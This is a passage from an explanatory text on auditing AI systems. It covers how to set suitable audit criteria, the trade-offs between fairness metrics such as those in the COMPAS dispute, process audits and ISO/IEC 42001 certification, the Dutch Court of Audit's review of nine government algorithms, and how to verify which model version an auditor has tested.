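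> In a hiring round the auditor picks, version 3 of the model must place well-qualified applicants from groups A and B in the top 100 at similar rates, with the lower rate at least 80% of the higher. Two recruiters who see neither names nor scores decide who is well qualified, and a third settles disagreements. If either group has fewer than 100 well-qualified applicants, the auditor reports no conclusion.

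### Five qualities of suitable criteria

Accountants judge whether criteria are suitable by five qualities listed in ISAE 3000, the IAASB's standard on *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*. The table applies these qualities to the vague criterion "the system is fair" and to the precise one above.

| Quality | What it means | "The system is fair" | The 80% criterion |
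|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps the intended readers decide | Readers care about the subject but cannot tell what the auditor checked | Helps an employer who worries about overlooking good people from group A |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to change the readers' decisions | Could include everything or almost nothing | Omits other groups, applicants who cannot use the online form, and how the model treats less qualified people |
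| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Two auditors could pick different metrics and disagree | Two auditors would follow the same procedure, though recruiters' ratings will vary somewhat |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | The vendor can adopt whichever meaning suits the model | Depends on who chose the groups and the 80% |
| Understandability | The intended readers can understand the result | Everyone understands the words, but in different ways | Clear after a short explanation |

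The IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as suitable criteria. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* summarises a report warning that, without suitable criteria, any conclusion about fairness or explainability is open to individual interpretation. Guidance from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, narrows the reliability test slightly, to consistent results from "similarly qualified practitioners". This matters for AI because an accountant and a statistician may read the same metric differently.

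The sharp criterion does well except on completeness. The auditor could add criteria, for instance on disability and age, or narrow the claim. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the IAASB allows an engagement on that aspect alone, though the auditor may then need to say in the report that it does not cover the whole subject. An accurate title for the report on the ranking model would be "equal chances for well-qualified applicants from groups A and B". Calling it a fairness audit would overstate what the auditor had checked.

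Auditors can examine some criteria less closely than others. The IAASB presumes that criteria from law or regulation are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. It extends the presumption to criteria from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process, if the criteria are relevant to what the readers need to know. Criteria designed for a single engagement are not presumed suitable, and they are unsuitable if they make the report misleading. The IAASB considers it desirable for the intended readers or the client to acknowledge that such criteria suit their purposes. For the ranking model, the vendor's agreement would be weak evidence that the criteria are suitable, because the vendor wants to pass. The employer's agreement would be stronger evidence, but the applicants, who have the most to lose, would probably never hear of the criteria. Criteria set by law can also fall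 short, because a legislature can choose a narrow measure, as critics of New York City's hiring law might point out.

### How the Fraunhofer catalogue derives criteria

Poretschkin and colleagues organise these decisions into a two-phase procedure. The assessor first derives specific criteria from the possible damage, then uses the evidence to judge the system as a whole.

The first step is to rate the protection needs for each dimension as low, medium or high, which determines which dimensions stay in the assessment. For fairness, the rating depends on how much the output affects people's personal rights. It is high for a system that grants visas or credit, medium for one that guesses a person's age from a photo, and low for one that predicts machine failures. The ranking model would probably be rated high, because it determines whose applications get read.

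In the risk analysis, the assessor identifies groups that the system might disadvantage. The catalogue starts from the categories in German equal-treatment law, such as ethnic origin, gender, religion, disability and age, and requires the assessor to add others that matter in context. For the ranking model, these might include people returning from parental leave. The assessor then sets objectives for how much risk may remain.

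The criteria follow from the objectives. For fairness, the catalogue offers 19 definitions, from equal acceptance rates to "counterfactual fairness". Whoever prepares the documentation must choose one or more, set a target interval for each resulting metric, justify both choices, and explain how to handle conflicts between definitions. Separate criteria cover bias in the training data. If an objective can't be expressed as a number, it can be described in words.

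The next step covers the measures the developer has taken to meet the criteria. Poretschkin and colleagues sort these by whether they apply to the data, the AI component, the software around it (the "embedding"), or daily operation. For the ranking model, the vendor might check old hiring decisions for bias, test each version by group, show recruiters a warning beside uncertain scores, and repeat the tests every quarter. Depending on the measure, the vendor has to supply documentation, a test report or a description of a process.

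To reach an overall judgement, the assessor considers whether the measures satisfy the criteria, first in each risk area, then in each dimension, and finally across dimensions. The assessor may accept a shortfall if it stays within reasonable limits and the developer can plausibly show that a conflict between properties makes it unavoidable.

The catalogue sets no minimum scores because Poretschkin and colleagues wanted it to work for every kind of AI application, and a score that suits one would be too lax or too strict for another. For example, a mistake is more acceptable in software that suggests how to complete a handwritten word than in software that verifies signatures on contracts. Leaving out minimum scores is reasonable, but it means whoever applies the catalogue has to choose them. Two competent assessors could both follow the procedure and set different target intervals for the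 same ranking model. By the IAASB's test, the catalogue is a good way to produce criteria, but their reliability and neutrality depend on who sets the numbers.

### A trial on facial emotion recognition

A trial in Austria shows how much this discretion matters. It examined the software for RIOT, an art installation that records the viewer's face with a webcam and changes the plot of a film according to the emotion it detects. Autischer, Kowald and Waxnegger, in *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, first applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to the original software. They judged that it could be certified for reliability if someone improved the testing and documentation. They judged it uncertifiable for fairness because nobody had defined any metrics or the groups to compare. They also found the catalogue systematic but slow and rigid, with some nearly redundant questions. They could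 not correct the faults they found because nobody was developing the software any more.

For a second attempt, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the model, improved it and assessed it themselves. They covered reliability and fairness but, for lack of time, left out other dimensions with medium protection needs. Before the improvements, the rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with about 54% accuracy. That figure did not show how uncertain the model was. Technical testing found that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when an even split over four emotions would give 25%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread probability across the emotions, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options.

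After the improvements, accuracy reached 68.19%, above the 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 78.7%. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions. The catalogue helped by leading them to collect information on gender, race and age and to look beyond accuracy. But the steps from property to criterion were weaker than their conclusion suggests.

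They do not explain why the minimum is 60%. They also tested the improved model on a different collection of images, so the gain of 14 percentage points may be partly due to easier images. Accuracy on blurred images was 54.89%, below the minimum, but they accepted this because whoever runs the installation can prevent blur. They count the rise in confidence as an improvement in reliability. However, if 78.7% is the average confidence over all predictions, the model's confidence now exceeds its accuracy by about ten percentage points. A criterion that compared confidence with accuracy, rather than rewarding high confidence, would have detected this.

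The fairness result raises more doubts. Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men. It was nearly 70% for faces labelled Caucasian and about 62% for those labelled African-American, a gap of 7.85 points. Autischer and colleagues call these gaps acceptable without giving a numerical limit. For people over 70, accuracy was 45.61%, at least 22 points below every other age group. Autischer and colleagues did not correct this gap because they could not find more training images and older people are not the installation's main audience. They add that it would need fixing before certification for other uses.

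The developers judged the gaps in their own system after seeing them, though their reasoning may be sound for an art installation. If they had set a limit of ten points beforehand, the model would have passed for gender and race but failed for age, and they would have had to argue openly for an exception. They acknowledge that certification by an independent body would provide additional validation.

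### Why fairness metrics conflict

Even an independent auditor who sets limits in advance must choose what to measure, and for fairness that choice can decide the result. A well-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool from the American company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that both claims could be true, and that an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards when one group reoffends more often than the other.

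The argument takes only a few lines of algebra. To apply it to hiring, suppose that a model puts some applicants on a shortlist, and that the auditor knows who is really suitable. For each group, let

- p be the base rate, the share of applicants who are suitable
- PPV be the positive predictive value, the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable
- FNR be the false negative rate, the share of suitable applicants whom the model leaves off the shortlist
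- FPR be the false positive rate, the share of unsuitable applicants whom the model puts on it.

In a group of N people, pN are suitable, and pN(1 − FNR) of these are on the shortlist. They make up a fraction PPV of the group's shortlisted applicants, so the number of unsuitable people on the shortlist is pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. There are (1 − p)N unsuitable people in the group altogether. Dividing the first number by the second gives Chouldechova's equation:

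FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two factors are the same for both groups and the first differs, so their false positive rates must differ, except in trivial cases such as a model that makes no mistakes. In the example below, each group has 600 applicants, and the base rate is 0.5 in group C and 0.2 in group D.

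| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 300 | 120 |
| Shortlisted applicants | 350 | 140 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 210 | 84 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| FNR | 30% | 30% |
| FPR | 47% | 12% |
| Selection rate | 58% | 23% |

For the same shortlist, an auditor who compares PPV or FNR will find no difference between the groups, while one who compares false positive rates will find that an unsuitable applicant from C is four times as likely to be shortlisted as one from D. The model also fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, because the selection rate for D is 40% of the rate for C.

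Different people care about different metrics. Recruiters want a place on the shortlist to mean the same thing for everyone, so they care about PPV. A suitable applicant cares about the false negative rate. Someone who believes that unequal schooling caused the difference in base rates may care most about selection rates. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

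The harm from an error also depends on the use. A false positive in hiring gives an unsuitable person an interview, but in a court it may give someone who would not reoffend a longer sentence. Chouldechova considers a policy under which high-risk defendants receive the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties is the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the rates in the table and penalties that differ by 100 days, the gap would be 35 days. No calculation can show whether that gap is worse than a risk rating that means different things for different groups. Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

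### Replies to the incompatibility result

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a parallel result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Nobody seriously disputes the mathematics, but people disagree about how much the result matters.

One reply is that auditors do not need exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) showed that many models can meet several criteria at once if the criteria allow small differences. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the theoretical results often overstated the practical conflict. In the equation, a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1 with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 give false positive rates of 10% and 2.5%. The gap falls from 35 points to 7.5, so an auditor who allows ten points would pass the model on PPV, FNR and false positive rate.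 The selection rates would still be far apart, at 50% and 20%. For an accurate model, then, allowing small differences largely resolves the conflict between PPV and error rates, but it does not reconcile either with equal selection when base rates differ this much.

Other researchers argue that some of the metrics measure fairness poorly, so violating them does not necessarily matter. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), a group's false positive rate depends on its mix of high-risk and low-risk people, and worse predictions can lower it. In hiring, if 300 plainly unsuitable people from group C also apply and the model rejects them all, the group's false positive rate drops from 47% to 23%, even though the model treats the existing applicants the same as before.

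The philosopher Hedden argues that most statistical criteria are not necessary for fairness. In Hedden's example, people receive coins with different chances of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts the tosses as well as anyone could. The algorithm seems to treat nobody unfairly, yet it can violate most of the criteria. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one response to Hedden is that the argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today and that the criteria may be necessary for some of them. The response seems right not to generalize directly from coins to hiring, because a coin's bias is a physical fact, while a record of who counted as a good applicant may contain old prejudice.

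Hedden's argument does not rule out calibration, the requirement that a given score should mean the same probability in every group. But *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* disputes this requirement too, partly because people do not normally regard a hiring process as unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration. *On Fairness and Calibration* shows that calibration is compatible with equalising only one kind of error across groups, and that any algorithm that achieves both is no better than an existing model with some of its predictions randomised.

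Changing the set-up can also reduce the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who apply calibration to the scores and equal error rates to the yes-or-no decisions made from them, and state the conditions under which both are possible. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the results for yes-or-no outcomes need not carry over to numerical predictions, though similar trade-offs reappear under some conditions. A vendor whose model predicts sales per month therefore cannot excuse unequal errors just by citing Chouldechova.

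None of this gives the auditor a metric that everyone must accept. Adding more metrics does not solve the problem, because *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a system as fair, although approximate fairness is achievable. A good score may also result from how the data was prepared. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

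The auditor should therefore report several metrics, including those on which the model does badly, and say in advance which one decides the result and who chose it. For the ranking model, the employer could choose equal chances for well-qualified applicants and explain that this fits the purpose of hiring. A reader who prefers equal selection rates can check the rates in the report and disagree with the employer's choice.

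### Yes-or-no, graded and argued criteria

Criteria also differ in the kind of answer they allow. ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation founded in 2016, wants every criterion to have a yes-or-no answer. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) models AI auditing on financial auditing and proposes that governments approve the criteria and independent bodies check them. *Comments of ForHumanity* (Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues, 2021), a submission to NIST, describes breaking the risks of AI into thousands of such criteria.

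The main argument for yes-or-no criteria is that auditors need to know exactly what they are vouching for if courts can hold them responsible for false assurance, as they can in finance. NTIA reports this view from ForHumanity's comments to the agency. ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems* adds that ambiguous criteria encourage cautious auditors to presume noncompliance, and that no auditor can certify an organisation as partly compliant. An auditor who could be sued will prefer "Did the vendor test version 3 before release?" to "Did the vendor test enough?" Yes-or-no answers also make vendors easier to compare.

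The objection is that such criteria reward what is easy to check. An auditor can confirm in a minute that the vendor has a written fairness policy, but needs weeks to find out whether the model overlooks good applicants. If each check counts as one item, a vendor gains most by writing policies. Under ForHumanity's rules, for example, organisations must satisfy a criterion marked "shall", but can meet one marked "should" by documenting why they accepted the risk of not following it. This gives organisations useful flexibility and leaves a record of the decision, but they could pass many criteria with well-written explanations for not following them.

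Yes-or-no criteria still require judgement. Carrier and colleagues' outline includes "contextually sufficient accuracy", and someone has to decide what is sufficient before the auditor can answer yes. The choice of criteria also depends on values. ForHumanity supports gender equality but, according to the manual, will leave it out of its criteria for countries that do not hold that principle. An auditor there could answer every question correctly and still certify a ranking model that prefers men. A sharp threshold also treats nearly identical results differently, as when the ranking model passes with 45 people from group A and fails with 44.

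Graded criteria avoid a single pass/fail threshold. Poretschkin and colleagues describe a proposal by the AI Ethics Impact Group for quality levels inspired by the energy labels on household appliances. An employer could see that one ranking model earned a B for fairness and another a D, and the vendor with the D would have a reason to improve even if a D were legal. But each boundary between grades is another threshold to justify. Each property should also have its own grade, because good documentation could compensate for unfair results in a single overall grade. Where no agreed standards exist, NTIA expects that an audit may weigh many factors, and it considers disclosure of scope and method especially important.

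An argued criterion requires the developer to make a case. In an assurance case, the developer states a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims, and links each of these to evidence. The auditor then examines whether the evidence is sound and whether the claims follow from it. Assurance cases usually concern safety, but Poretschkin and colleagues cite work by Hauer, Adler and Zweig that uses them for the fairness of algorithmic decisions. The catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues similarly has the developer argue that its measures control the risks.

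The vendor of the ranking model might claim that well-qualified applicants from groups A and B have similar chances when employers use the model for office jobs. To support this, the vendor would have to argue that:

- the test applications resemble those the employer receives, with a comparison of jobs, regions and qualifications as evidence
- the recruiters' ratings are a fair guide to suitability, with the rate of agreement between recruiters as evidence
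- the measured gap is small enough, with the test results and a justification of the 80% as evidence
- the result will last, with the plan for retesting new versions as evidence.

An auditor might accept the third point and reject the second. Two recruiters can agree because they share the same prejudice, so their agreement does not show that their ratings are fair. An auditor who asked only a yes-or-no question about whether two recruiters had rated the applications would have missed this. The approach also suits new kinds of system where nobody has yet written a sensible list of questions.

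But the developer writes the argument and can steer it away from unfavorable evidence, so the auditor needs enough expertise to notice what is missing. Two experts may also disagree about whether the case is convincing, which counts against this approach under the IAASB's reliability test. An auditor who may be liable for the conclusion will also find it hard to sign a statement that an argument is persuasive.

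The weaknesses of these forms are largely complementary, so an audit can combine them. For the ranking model, the 80% criterion should have a yes-or-no answer, so that neither side can reinterpret the result afterwards. The choice of metric, the 80% threshold and the recruiters' ratings need a supporting argument, which the auditor should examine before anyone runs the test.

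## Process audits of how a system is built and run

Some criteria, such as a duty to test every version before release, concern what a vendor does rather than what its model outputs. Checking them requires a process audit, which mostly examines controls. A control is a measure that prevents an error or catches it in time, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to the model.

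### From scope to conclusion

The auditor and the client first define the scope, for example the ranking model and the software that feeds applications into it, from January to December. The vendor then describes its controls, and the auditor matches them to the criteria. Any criterion without a matching control is already a finding.

Suppose one criterion for data quality is that the model must score every application an employer sends, complete and unaltered. Applications can get lost without the applicant or the recruiter noticing, for instance when the software cannot open a file. The vendor describes a control in which a program compares, after each import, the number of applications received with the number scored. If the numbers differ, an engineer must find the cause before recruiters see the ranking.

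The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) includes a similar comparison of input with output among its checks. The Algemene Rekenkamer, or Netherlands Court of Audit, is the independent auditor of the Dutch central government. It found that organisations processing data in bulk often relied on error messages instead, and assumed that a system was working properly if it produced none.

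The auditor next considers whether the control would work if everyone followed it. This one would show that every file was processed, but not that it was processed correctly. If the software turns 60 files into blank pages and the model scores them, both counts are still 2,000 and nobody investigates. The vendor needs a second control, such as setting aside any application with fewer than 50 words for a person to read.

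A well-designed control helps only if people carry it out, so the auditor also checks whether it operated throughout the period. Say the vendor ran 250 imports during the year. The auditor picks 25 at random, collects the records for each, and interviews the engineers separately. The evidence supports the control if:

- a dated comparison exists for all 25 imports, and its count of applications received agrees with the employer's own records
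- wherever the numbers differed, a note explains the cause, and the access log shows that recruiters saw the ranking only afterwards
- the engineers describe the routine in the same way and can show the auditor how they handle an alert.

Evidence against the control includes a missing comparison, recruiters having seen a ranking of 1,940 out of 2,000 applications when nobody had written a note, or an engineer admitting to dismissing alerts because most are false.

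Lapses may have occurred even if the sample contains none. If the engineers skipped the check on 25 of the 250 imports, a random sample of 25 would miss every lapse about 6% of the time. If they skipped it on 12, that chance rises to about 27%.

Auditors call each departure from a control a deviation, and they have to establish its cause and effect. A missing comparison is harmless if the program crashed and an engineer counted by hand. If it is missing because the only person who knew the routine was on holiday, there are probably more lapses, and the auditor should examine every import from those weeks. Another control may also have caught the error, such as a list sent to employers of everyone the model scored.

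The conclusion should treat design and operation separately. For this control, the auditor might write that it was suitable for detecting lost applications but not damaged ones, and that it operated all year with one exception. Accountants call a report on design at a single date "type 1" and a report that also covers operation over a period "type 2". Germany's AIC4 catalogue for cloud-based AI uses the same distinction. Customers should check which type of report they have, since a vendor could get a type 1 report on controls it introduced the week before.

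### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can have their processes certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It sets requirements for the management system through which an organisation directs its work on AI. Management has to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation has to assess risks, including the consequences of its systems for individuals and society, run internal audits, and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, system life cycles, and suppliers. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

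The organisation largely decides how strict its controls are. For example, it must define its own data quality requirements and make sure its data meets them. One vendor might tolerate 3% unreadable applications and another 0.1%, and both could comply.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the bodies that issue these certificates. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. The general standard bars certifiers from offering consultancy on management systems. It also requires them to conduct the first audit in two stages, checking first whether the organisation is ready and then whether its management system works in practice. After that, they return at least once a year and renew the certificate every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know about the technology and how much time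 they must allow for an audit.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation works, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the people who examine it, so neither is a standard for certifying products. Product certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17065, and certifiers of management systems must forbid their clients from putting the certification mark on a product. If the vendor of the ranking model holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an employer can infer that the vendor has a procedure for assessing effects on applicants, but not that the model treats applicants fairly or that the auditor looked at any scores. The certificate may also cover only one office or product line.

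### The Dutch framework and its five perspectives

A certificate reveals little about what the auditor found. The Netherlands Court of Audit, by contrast, publishes both its questions and its results. It introduced its framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), at a time when ministries had general rules for privacy and computer security but no common requirements for algorithms. The Court collected existing standards, laws and research, and held a brainstorming session with officials who worked with algorithms. The version it used in 2022 has 63 questions, and looks at an algorithm from five perspectives:

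- *Governance and accountability* (8 questions) covers matters such as whether the organisation has defined the algorithm's purpose, monitors it, and has written agreements with suppliers.
- *Model and data* (24 questions) includes whether the data is representative, whether developers kept training and test data apart, and whether anyone monitors the output.
- *Privacy* (15 questions) follows the EU's data protection regulation.
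- *IT general controls* (16 questions) are basic security measures, such as limits on who can change the code, logs of changes, and backups.
- *Ethics* has no questions of its own. The Court links principles such as fairness and human autonomy to questions under the other four headings.

According to the INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, the Court also tested the framework's usefulness in the 2021 project by applying it to a decision tree that recommended extra checks on citizens' applications, a system that detected substandard objects, and facial recognition for entry to a building. The Court wanted to improve the framework's questions and gave no verdict on the three systems.

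Two of the three organisations could not show, at least at short notice, that their IT controls were adequate, partly because outside parties managed the systems. In another case, privacy law had prevented the organisation from storing the data, so the auditors could not check afterwards whether the algorithm had been fair. The trial also showed that auditors need to interpret the questions. One agency deliberately withheld the reasons for a warning so that officials would investigate themselves instead of simply following the algorithm, and it would have been a mistake to mark this down as poor explainability.

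### Nine algorithms, three passes

For its 2022 audit, the Court chose nine algorithms in use, favouring those with a large effect on citizens or businesses and those it thought most likely to go wrong. It therefore warned against drawing general conclusions about government from the results. Each organisation supplied documents and explained how it limited the risks in the framework. At least two auditors then rated every control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, using the documents, interviews and what they observed during them.

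The auditors also rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant high risk unless the context or another measure reduced it, and a high risk on one important element was enough to fail the algorithm. The organisations could respond before the Court settled its findings. For example, the draft report stated that the National Office for Identity Data had no public privacy policy, and the Court removed the passage when the office proved that it had one.

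Three algorithms met all the basic requirements, as the Court reported in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Type | Result | Main shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Assesses medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Pass | — |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Data exchange | Pass | — |
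| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments they should check | Data exchange | Pass | — |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Sorts applications for pandemic support by risk | Simple risk model | Fail | IT controls |
| Benefits department | Assesses claims for housing benefit | Decision tree | Fail | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Decision tree | Fail | IT controls |
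| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Search function | Fail | Outsourcing; IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Image recognition | Fail | Outsourcing; unknown variables; no privacy assessment; IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Learned system | Fail | No bias checks; no privacy assessment; unnecessary data; IT controls |

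Most of the shortcomings found were in controls. None of the six organisations that failed knew whether only authorised staff could access or change the algorithm and its data. The migration directorate and the identity office had outsourced their algorithms without documenting the necessary controls. The identity office's contract contained no clear agreements about the photo checker, so the office could not verify that the checker still worked properly.

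The Court established much less about the models. Six organisations used no variables likely to encourage discrimination, such as nationality. Two others needed information about nationality or residence to apply the law, and the identity office did not know which variables its supplier used. Most organisations did not check for bias, so the Court could not rule it out. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so it was unclear whether its decisions were right. The Court found gaps in what the organisations knew about their models, but did not show that any of the nine gave biased results.

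The three algorithms that passed were all technically simple, and both complex ones failed. This is weak evidence that complex systems are harder to control, because both complex algorithms would have failed about 42% of the time if the three passes had been assigned at random among the nine algorithms.

When members of parliament asked for an evaluation of the police's Criminality Anticipation System (CAS), the justice minister replied that the Court's audit had tested the controls around CAS and had not evaluated the system itself (Mutluer, Van Baarle and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). The minister also objected that the Court had judged the police by the EU's data protection regulation, when a separate Dutch law governs police data. The police believed that this law did not require a privacy assessment for CAS, because its predictions concerned areas and not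 people. If the minister was right about the law, the Court used an unsuitable criterion, but this would affect only the privacy findings and not the finding that bias checks were lacking.

### What happened after the audit

The state secretary for digitisation promised to address the shortcomings and asked ministry experts whether the six algorithms could stay in use in the meantime. Based on the experts' assessments, the state secretary was satisfied that the algorithms could. The Netherlands Court of Audit called the reactions of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions.

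Ministers act on most of the Court's advice. Algemene Rekenkamer (2023) found that 71% of 513 recommendations from 2017 to 2022 had led to measures for improvement. However, that figure covers every subject the Court audits, and a measure does not always solve the problem.

Later evidence on AI is less encouraging. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 government organisations were using, or had used, 433 AI systems. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether performance met expectations, in some cases because they had never set goals. The Court's 2021 framework lists defining the purpose as its first item, so publishing the framework had not been enough to get every organisation to do even this.

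The police eventually abandoned CAS. As justice minister, Van Weel (2026) explained why to parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*. The criteria formulated for CAS no longer met current norms, its exact operational value was unclear, and the police did not think the repairs were worth the effort. They decided this after they began to strengthen their own reviews of algorithms, about two years after the Court's audit. It is hard to tell how much the audit contributed to the decision.

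### Two pilots with machine learning

Seven of the nine Dutch algorithms were technically simple. In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) tried out a process audit on two systems that use machine learning. They adapted a procedure of planning, fieldwork and reporting from ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors.

Auditors normally plan around a list of known risks, but such lists are hard to obtain for machine learning. Benbouzid and colleagues therefore divided a system's life into four stages: formalisation (specifying what it should do), data management, model management, and deployment. They assigned questions from ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list, to the steps in these stages. The auditor selects the relevant steps, which determine the questions to ask and the documents to expect. During fieldwork, the auditor compares the developers' specifications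 with what they built, and can add other tests if the developers seem to have measured the wrong thing.

The first pilot concerned an automotive supplier's software, which helps engineers calibrate a safety component. It shows them a ranked list of settings, and they choose one. The auditors looked at formalisation, model management and deployment. They could not inspect the actual data or all the models from development because some of this material was no longer accessible.

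The auditors found that the screen did not clearly show how uncertain the recommendations were, and that the system did not record which settings the engineers chose. As a result, nobody could tell whether the engineers were relying on it too much. They suggested logging the choices and running trials with the list shuffled. An engineer who still picks the top setting when a better one is further down is probably trusting the list too much. The auditors also recommended documenting thresholds for acceptable performance.

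In the second pilot, the auditors examined the vision system of GARMI, a robot for helping elderly people. During rehabilitation exercises, the robot analyses the patient's face and stops if the expression indicates pain. The project was at an early stage and had not produced enough records about its data and models for a full audit. The auditors instead listed what the developers should document and asked them to show that recording patients' faces and movements complied with data protection law.

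Both systems came from members of the consortium that developed the procedure, so these were not external audits in the strict sense, and neither ended in a pass or a fail. The pilots show how much timing matters, since the auditors arrived too late for some of the evidence in the first case and too early in the second. Benbouzid and colleagues recommend auditing throughout development and suggest that, for high-risk systems, auditors might work alongside the developers. This would preserve more evidence but make the auditors somewhat less independent.

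Benbouzid and colleagues also acknowledge that such audits depend heavily on the auditee's own specifications and can share their blind spots.

### Auditable records and the work behind them

The accounting scholar Michael Power made a broader criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can seldom observe the quality of work directly, so they examine an organisation's internal controls, and organisations learn to produce records that suit this kind of examination. According to Power, the records may then lose their connection with the work, so that a few people satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. Or the work itself may change to suit the audit, and people may neglect whatever is hard to document.

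Both could happen at the vendor of the ranking model. Engineers who know that an auditor will sample their notes may answer every alert within minutes by writing "file error, resolved". The number of deviations would then fall to zero even though applications would still go missing.

The Dutch audit offers some support for Power. In written answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022), the government pointed out that the Court had rated 23 of the police's measures as effective. It added that the police had taken most of the other measures but had not recorded them well enough. According to another Tweede Kamer document, the minister responded to the finding about bias by asking the police to tighten their procedures for recording such checks. Better records could improve the result of the next audit even if the predictions stayed the same.

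The Court found in its 2024 investigation that organisations have an incentive to classify their AI systems as low risk, because EU law imposes extra conditions on high-risk ones.

Still, the Court had good reason not to give full credit for undocumented work. If a police analyst checked CAS for bias and kept no notes, nobody else could tell what the check covered or repeat it after the next update.

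Process audits are also needed because many failures begin in governance. Testing the identity office's photo checker could have shown whether it rejected some groups more often, but not that the office had no contractual means of checking the software itself. The Dutch benefits department used a model from 2013 to 2020 to select claims for manual checks, and the data protection authority found its use of nationality discriminatory. A technical audit could have exposed the variable, but to find out why it stayed in use, an auditor would have to ask who reviewed the model, when, and what authority they had to stop it.

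A further argument for process audits is that a test of one version is no guide to the next. If the vendor of the ranking model releases twelve versions a year, an audit of its release procedure covers all twelve and gives some reason for confidence in the thirteenth. The identity office (RvIG, 2022) relied on a control of this kind in its reply to the Court, stating that its change procedure barred the supplier from altering the algorithm in a new version without the office's knowledge. This control is useful only if the office then tests the change, so an auditor should ask to see those tests.

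These arguments justify process audits, but the records may still be misleading, as Power objects. An auditor can reduce that risk by preferring records that the work itself generates, such as automatic logs, to documents that staff write for the audit. The auditor can also repeat some of the checks. For the data-quality control, the auditor could take one import from the sample, open the employer's original files, and check whether each application has a model score. If 60 have none and the engineer wrote "resolved" in the note, the auditor has reason to doubt the other notes too.

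## Technical audits of the system itself

Tracing one import of applications to its scores already tests the system on a small scale. In a full technical audit, the auditor first specifies which version of the system to audit and obtains access to it, then chooses a test for each criterion, runs the tests, and reports each result with the conditions under which it holds.

### From version to report

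Auditors need to confirm that the version they test is the one the vendor installs, because their findings may not apply to a different version. Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing*, written for the European Data Protection Board, therefore has auditors look for a version number, a creation date, a version history and a digital signature over the whole package. The signature depends on a hash, a short string computed from the files. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so the auditor can check that the tested and installed packages are identical. For the ranking model, the package should include the software that extracts text from CVs, because changing that software may change how the model ranks people.

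An auditor who can only send queries cannot hash the system's files to check that it stayed the same during the audit. As a partial substitute, the auditor can submit the same 50 applications at the start and end. If the model normally gives identical applications identical scores, any difference means that the vendor changed something in between. Matching scores are weaker evidence that nothing changed, since a change may affect only other applications.

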